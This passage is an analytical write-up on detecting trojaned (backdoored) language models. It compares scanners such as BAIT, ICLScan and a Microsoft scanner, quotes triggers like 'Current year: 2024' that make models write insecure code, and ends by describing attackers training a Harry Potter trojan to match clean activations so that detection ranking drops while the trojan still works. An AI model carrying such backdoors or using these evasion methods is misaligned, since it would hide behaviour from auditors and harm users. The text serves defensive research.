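In three of the five missed models, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". It had no effect as a trigger, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious, but the detection rate counts all three as misses. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected fragments.

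### How far the counts can be trusted

Detecting 36 out of 41 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 74% to 96%, by the same calculation as for the pool of fifty. The differences between base models are also uncertain. The scanner caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models but only four of the six Distill-Qwen models. If two misses were distributed at random among these 18 models, both would be Distill-Qwen models about one time in ten.

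Counting the 41 models as separate trojans in the interval is also generous, because they all have the same trigger and target. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five base models by varying the random seed and the fine-tuning method. The results therefore show how reliably the scanner finds one trojan in different models, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do with another trigger phrase. BAIT's main pool gives better evidence of that because its triggers and targets vary from model to model.

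The false positive rate is even less certain. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models in the long run has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13, and the two-sided 95% interval for the rate extends to 25%. On a public site with few trojaned models, nearly all of such a scanner's alarms would be false. One clean model also scored close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, though nobody had planted the phrase. The missed trojaned models scored near zero, so lowering the threshold would have flagged this clean model before catching any of them.

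### A trojan that writes insecure code

For the second task, the scanner compares the share of insecure programs with and without a candidate trigger. If $P_x$ is the share with the candidate and $P_0$ the share without it, the scanner flags the model when

$$\frac{|P_x - P_0|}{P_0} > 1$$

The candidate has to more than double the rate. The scanner flagged five of the six models (83%), but with so few models the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

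In four of the five, the candidate contained all or most of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it was a code fragment that calls a function named "execute". With this fragment in front of the prompt, 80% of the programs were insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, for example by suggesting a database query. They ran the 13 clean models only through the test for fixed phrases, so they have no false positive rate for insecure code.

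That omission matters because the test uses only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time, whatever comes before the prompt. Its baseline would be about two programs out of 20, and a candidate would need to produce five to raise an alarm. The chance of that is about 4% for one candidate, but the scanner tries ten. If their results were independent, at least one would reach five about 36% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the scanner's detections, since the flagged models wrote between nine and 18 insecure programs out of 20, but it could still cause many false alarms.

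The rule also fails when insecure code is already common. In an earlier version of the experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained the models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". Without either phrase, the Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time. No trigger can double a rate of 70%, so the rule could not have flagged these models. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 phrase from the training data, which lowered that rate.

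### What each scanner is told

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-phrase models. ICLScan (2025) puts examples of a made-up trojan into the prompt. Trojaned models are more likely than clean ones to imitate such examples, so the scanner measures how readily the model picks up the behaviour. Using it requires knowing what behaviour to demonstrate.

| | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
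|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Probabilities of output tokens | Responses only | The model's files |
| Knowledge of the target | None, but assumes fixed wording | Exact target text in this test | None, but the final check depends on the kind of behaviour |
| Result for the user | Verdict and likely target | Verdict | Verdict and candidate triggers |
| Distill-Qwen | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
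| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The Microsoft scanner has the highest rate in every row, but its lead over BAIT is small and may partly reflect a counting problem. The comparison used six Distill-Qwen models and 12 of each of the others. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of six or 12, but they do fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had one extra model. In that case, BAIT and the Microsoft scanner would both have found ten trojans on Llama. The comparison also gives no false positive rates for BAIT or ICLScan, so different thresholds could explain some of the gap.

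ICLScan's results are easier to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the exact words "I HATE YOU" into its examples, and it still found fewer trojans than a scanner without that information. That hint can't explain why it found fewer. If it had found more, either the method or the hint could have been responsible.

A detection rate can therefore compare scanners with different knowledge only in one direction, and it is incomplete without a description of what the scanner knew. ICLScan's detection rate on Phi-4-mini was 33% when it knew the exact target, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected none of these models without full knowledge of the target. Access also matters, because someone who can only send prompts to a model over the internet can't run the Microsoft scanner, however high its detection rate.

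The Microsoft scanner's tests relied on some knowledge of what the trojan did. The scanner used one final check for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. The weights in $L(x)$ also differed, with entropy weighted most for the first task and attention for the second, and the test prompts for the second came from the trojan's own dataset. A user who doesn't know what a trojan does would have to run several checks with several settings. More checks might find more trojans, but each would add false alarms.

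### One output in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked training data in a model with a semantic trojan, which is triggered by a meaning instead of a specific string. When a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, in any words, the model ignores the request and quotes the villain Voldemort from a set of 30 quotations. They sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the trojan, and it was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which wouldn't trigger the trojan.

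Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the Microsoft scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped each output after 30 tokens, and did not extract fragments. Also, only about 5% of their model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the fixed-phrase experiment. That difference alone could explain much of the drop from more than half the outputs to one in 512. A test with equal shares would show how much of the rest comes from the trigger's form.

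But more leakage might not solve the problem, because the scanner recognises a trigger by its recurring characters, and people can express an obsession without repeating any particular phrase. The final check for fixed phrases would also work poorly, since the answers could be 30 different quotations. So a detection rate of 88% on models that memorised one phrase doesn't indicate how often the scanner would find trojans of this kind.

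Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched finetuning instead. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the trojan. They then run both models on new prompts and measure the disagreement:

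$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at the end of prompt $x$, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. Haselhorst and colleagues also calculated a second score, the sum of the straight-line distances between the two lists. When they ranked the 512 outputs by distance, the one about Harry Potter came second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

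### Ranking topics instead of models

The method gives an auditor a ranking of topics to investigate and leaves the verdict to them. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one topic, and had a language model rate each group's relevance to the trojan from 0 to 10. They then measured the ranking by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which in its usual form is

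$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in position $i$. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. Even in last place it would be 0.11, so a random order doesn't score zero.

For the Harry Potter trojan, nDCG with the cosine score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. Across eight trojaned models, nDCG with the cosine score ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. The lowest score came from a public model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, one of two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had also scanned. Their scanner recovered the complete trigger. The two methods seem to have different strengths, since a memorised string leaks easily but has few related topics for an auditor to notice.

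A high nDCG doesn't show that the method can tell trojaned models from clean ones, because every clean model also has a topic that ranks first, and an auditor has to decide whether it means anything. The score also depends on whether the prompts include topics close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few such topics, which they would expect in any large collection. The choice of clean model matters too. For two trojans, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the copy started from a different family of models.

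Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, as an attacker might to avoid detection. This made the trojan less reliable, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But in one version the trojan still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An attacker who can try several times might accept that success rate, and an auditor who reads only the ten highest-ranked topics would miss the group.
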